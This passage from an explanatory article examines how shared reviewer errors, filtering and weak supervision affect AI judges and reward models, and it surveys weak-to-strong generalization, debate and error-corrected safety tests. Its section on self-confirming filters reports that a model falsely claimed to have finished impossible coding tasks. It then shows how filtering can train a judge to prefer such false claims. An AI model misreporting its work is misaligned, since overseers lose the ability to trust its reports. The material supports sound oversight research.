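| Unfiltered | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| After one model | 114 | 96 | 18 |
| After both models | 104 | 88 | 16 |

The filter as a whole removed 24 doubtful labels and 22 good ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from the model that checked the pairs first. The other model removed only 2 more doubtful labels, along with 8 more good ones. The filter doesn't seem to have simply kept the easy pairs, because the annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2.

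About 15% of the remaining labels contradict the human majority, and all of them match the verdicts of both filter models. Chang and colleagues tested 25 AI evaluators on the finished dataset and flagged three for possible contamination because those models had helped to build it. Models closely related to those three might have a smaller advantage that nobody flagged.

The safer course is to leave the test set unfiltered, or to have people recheck it without seeing the filter's verdicts.

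### Why votes, weights and repeated questions miss shared errors

Suppose every reviewer is wrong on the same 10% of items, perhaps because the wrong answer comes with a convincing table. On the other items, each reviewer makes independent mistakes 11% of the time. Each is therefore right about 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of five reviewers is wrong on 11% of all items, and adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10%.

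Shared errors also make reviewers seem more reliable than they are. Any two of these reviewers agree on 82% of items. A developer who assumes that their mistakes are independent will calculate that each is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. Repeated questions and reward gaps don't expose the shared mistake either, because the reviewers, and any model trained on their labels, will probably rely on the table again.

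Such errors are more common in some kinds of work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". The paper is mainly about AI agents that do research on AI safety, but its argument also applies to judges. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. If reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of unsupported assumptions, a model trained on their verdicts will soon stop making arithmetic slips, and most of its remaining errors will be ones that reviewers rarely catch.

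Adding AI reviewers may not provide much independent evidence, because models with the same weights or training data tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes no person would, which human reviewers may not think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to a model that it is being tested.

Scientists have often corrected shared errors through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up this idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this kind of correction, because people might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This argument applies less to a judge that grades everyday answers, where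 users' complaints can expose a mistake before it does much harm.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

A model trained on flawed labels doesn't have to end up as flawed as the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human reviewer:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
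2. The supervisor labelled new items, mistakes included, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

In a test with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the large model trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore closed 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the large model (7.6 of 18.3 points). This is likely because the student already knew much of what it needed from its earlier training, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

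Students beat their supervisors in almost every comparison. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which is the case closest to an AI judge, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues also tried an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which lets the student disagree with its supervisor. The student trains towards a mixture of two verdicts:

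target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once α is 0.75, if the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student thinks it is correct, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. On the language tasks, this method raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

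For reward models, the team got its best results with a different method, which first trained the student to write the answers in the comparison data without telling it which ones people had preferred. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping the training at the best moment would have brought the total share recovered to 30–40%, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

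In one experiment, the team filtered the labels, keeping only the 5–20% about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when about 60% of all the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were.

### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

These results are encouraging for random mistakes but less so for mistakes that reviewers share. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. Student models became far more accurate than the labels when the labels were flipped at random, but they quickly learned the pattern when the flipped labels were those of the longest prompts.

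In an extreme version, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss. Human errors may be closer to this extreme than to random flips, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say. They give this as a reason their results could be too optimistic.

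Their results also show the problem with agreement scores. In a few of the most successful tests, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the supervisor's labels, so a developer who had only those labels would have underestimated its accuracy.

Later work mostly looks for the conditions under which the method works. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the supervisor must perform well on new data and be statistically calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train for too long on its labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the need to check whether the student can already answer correctly. *DC-W2S* (2026) looks for the most useful subset of noisy labels for training judges that score each step of biological reasoning.

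Another concern is that the data a judge sees in use may differ from its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes RAVEN, a method in which the student learns how to weight several supervisors. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one it was. But like any weighting of reviewers, this can't remove a mistake they all make. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models whose training and test preferences differ. As its title suggests, an improvement on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

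### Planning for human errors in unknown places

If nobody knows where the shared errors are, a developer can try to design a process that tolerates some of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post by Geoffrey Irving of AISI, does this for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person answers the questions on which the argument turns. Irving assumes that

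people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly

without assuming which ones. In the debate, Alice argues for the claim and Bob argues against it. Bob writes a rule that marks certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with whatever he likes. His rule may mark no more than a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives errors on any such fraction of questions.

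Suppose Alice claims that "45" is the right answer in the dates example. If her case rests on one person's count, Bob can rewrite that count. Her case is stronger with several separate arguments, such as a check on a calendar and a count of six weeks and three days. But if they all depend on one person's reading of the counting instructions, Bob only has to rewrite that reading.

The main difficulty is deciding which questions the fraction refers to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer an argument towards that 1%. A commenter raises the related objection that the questions bearing on any single claim may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob could rewrite them all, and then Alice could hardly ever win.

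Measuring ε is also hard where there are no known answers. A reply to the post suggests having expert teams with more time check a sample of questions. It also suggests raising ε until the debates stop being useful, then lowering it a little. That would set ε by convenience rather than by how often people are wrong.

Debate can't correct every kind of human error. Irving points out in a comment that if people are systematically biased, even checking every branch of an argument could lead to an unsafe conclusion. A debate that checks only a few branches would then reach the same conclusion faster, unless its rules happen to work despite that type of bias.

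AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether simpler measures help, such as weighting verdicts by reviewers' confidence, letting reviewers discuss an item first, giving them more time, or having a second copy of the AI system point out flaws in an answer. The measures that bring in new information seem more promising for shared errors. Weighting by confidence could make these errors worse when a persuasive answer has made everyone sure of the wrong verdict. Reviewers who get AI assistance may ignore good advice or follow bad advice too readily.

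### Filters that confirm their own bias

A filter model can also remove correct judgments that conflict with its own mistake, so that the reviewers appear to share it. This matters most when reviewers object to something that AI systems tend to do. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. If a reviewer notices such a claim and rightly marks the answer down, a filter that fails to detect the false claim will treat the reviewer's verdict as an error.

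Suppose 1,000 records each compare an honest report of unfinished work with a false claim of success. The reviewer spotted the problem and chose the honest report in 600 of them. The filter picks the false claim 70% of the time, regardless of what the reviewer chose, and deletes the labels that don't match its pick.

| | Honest report preferred | False claim preferred | Reward gap for the honest report |
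|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 600 | 400 | +0.41 |
| After filtering | 180 | 280 | −0.44 |

A judge trained on the original records would learn to prefer honesty slightly, but one trained on the filtered records learns to prefer the false claim. If the developer then uses this second judge to filter the original records again, deleting every record that contradicts its ranking, only the 400 mistaken labels remain, and the judge agrees with all of them.

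The confidence loss described above carries the same risk, because it pulls a model towards its own verdicts whether or not they are right. Having two models select data for each other, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps only with mistakes the models don't share.

A developer can look for this problem by grouping the deleted judgments by type of complaint. If a filter deletes 5% of complaints about layout and 40% of complaints about false claims, someone should read the deleted complaints about false claims before training. It is also safer to have the filter send objections to AI behaviour to a person instead of deleting them, and to use a filter from a different model family than the model under review.

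### Building a trusted set

Most of these problems call for some labels that are more reliable than the rest. A trusted set also makes it possible to estimate flip rates for loss correction. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Draw items at random from the kind of work the judge will do, including items on which every reviewer agreed. A set made up only of disputed items can't reveal a shared error.
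2. Hide the original labels and the judge's verdicts from the experts.
3. Have at least two experts decide each item separately, with enough time to look things up and the option of saying that neither answer is better.
4. Let them discuss the items on which they differ, and mark an item as open if the facts don't settle it.
5. Keep the test items out of training, and use separate items to tune the filter.

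A few hundred items are enough to estimate the labels' overall accuracy, but estimates for separate subjects need more.

If experts are too expensive for a full sample, they can review only the items where the judge and the labels disagree. Out of 1,000 items, the independent judge from the opening example disagrees with the labels on 230, and experts would find it right on 190 of them and wrong on 40, so it is 15 percentage points more accurate than the labels. The copying judge disagrees on 50 items and is right on all of them, so it is 5 points more accurate. Reviewing disagreements correctly ranks the independent judge higher, even though the copying judge agrees with the labels more often. But it doesn't show how many mistakes the judge and the reviewers share, so the developer should also have experts check a random sample of items where the judge and the labels agree.

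Experts can share errors too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether. It helps to choose experts with different training and to ask for evidence with each verdict.

### Items with answers that anyone can check

Testing a judge on tasks such as mathematics and programming can avoid this dependence on opinion, because the answers can be checked. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with separate sections for human preference and verifiable correctness. According to *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by the same team, the preference section has 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena. The correctness section has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that the team could verify as right or wrong.

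The two sections are most useful together. A judge can do well on the votes by copying voters' mistakes, but copying them won't help it on the correctness section. If a new filter raises the preference score and lowers the correctness score, it has probably taught the judge more about what reviewers like than about which answers are right. Frick and colleagues also used reward models to train language models and had the public compare the results, to find out which scores best predict the outcome of training.

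Verifiable items cover only part of what judges do, and success on easy items may not extend to hard ones. In one of Burns and colleagues' experiments, models trained on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. A judge that is reliable on school mathematics could similarly fail on a research proof.

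### Allowing for the judge's errors in a test

Developers also use judges to decide whether another system is safe enough. Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate and the system fails 30% of the time, but the judge catches only 60% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. The judge will report a failure rate of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 21.5%, so a developer who doesn't correct for its errors will approve a system that exceeds the limit.

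Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of human labels. They use the set to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They then convert the limit on the true failure rate, α, into a limit on the rate that the judge reports:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

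A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% should flag 30% of answers when the true failure rate is 25%. Because chance affects all of these estimates, the system passes only if the judge flags less than

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-labelled set. The value 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a system at the limit to about 5%.

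Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label 100, of which 25 are bad. To pass the test, the judge must flag less than 25.0% of answers, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. A standard test that used only the 100 human labels would require an observed failure rate below 17.9%, so the judge's 10,000 labels add little. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a true failure rate of 24.1% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the difference between 18.8% and 24.1% the "Oracle Gap". Most of it comes from having so few human labels. With 1,000 of them, a true failure rate of 22.8% would be low enough.

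The team tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, and the results matched the theory. A rival approach, prediction-powered inference, often detects safe systems more reliably with the same data, but it doesn't explicitly model the judge's error rates, which help a developer choose a judge. Both approaches treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers and the judge all miss the same failures, the estimated TPR will be too high and the test will pass systems that should fail.

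### When more than one label is right

Some items have no single correct label for a trusted set to record. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider reviewers who must call a comment either toxic or not toxic even though they find both answers reasonable. If the labels split evenly, half of the reviewers may firmly hold each view, or all of them may accept both. They prove that forced choices can't distinguish these two cases, even when nobody makes mistakes. The form must either offer an option for every possible view, including one such as "maybe" for accepting both, or let reviewers mark every label they find reasonable.

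In the team's simulations, using a form with these options and one rating per item worked as well for choosing judges as using a forced-choice form with three ratings per item. Even when reviewers were wrong 30% of the time, their mistakes had less effect on which judge came out best than differences in how people and judges resolved ambiguous items. But the simulated judges had not learned any of the reviewers' mistakes, so the simulations didn't test a judge that copies them.

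The researchers also compared five commercial models, now outdated, as judges of toxic comments. People had labelled the comments on a form that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that someone who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often the judge chosen by each measure made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment.

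| How the developer chooses a judge | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common label | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Accuracy in predicting how many people accept each label | 6% | 26% | 52% | 79% | 96% |
| Best of the five judges | 61% | 66% | 68% | 84% | 100% |

The paper's main result, that the usual method can choose a judge 34% worse than the best alternative, matches the column for β = 0.3. When β is 0.2 or less, the usual method picks the best judge and the alternative does worse, far worse at β = 0. The choice of judge therefore depends on β, which the researchers had to assume. A separate "hard to say" button, with a follow-up question about whether "toxic" would also be reasonable, would have let them measure it.
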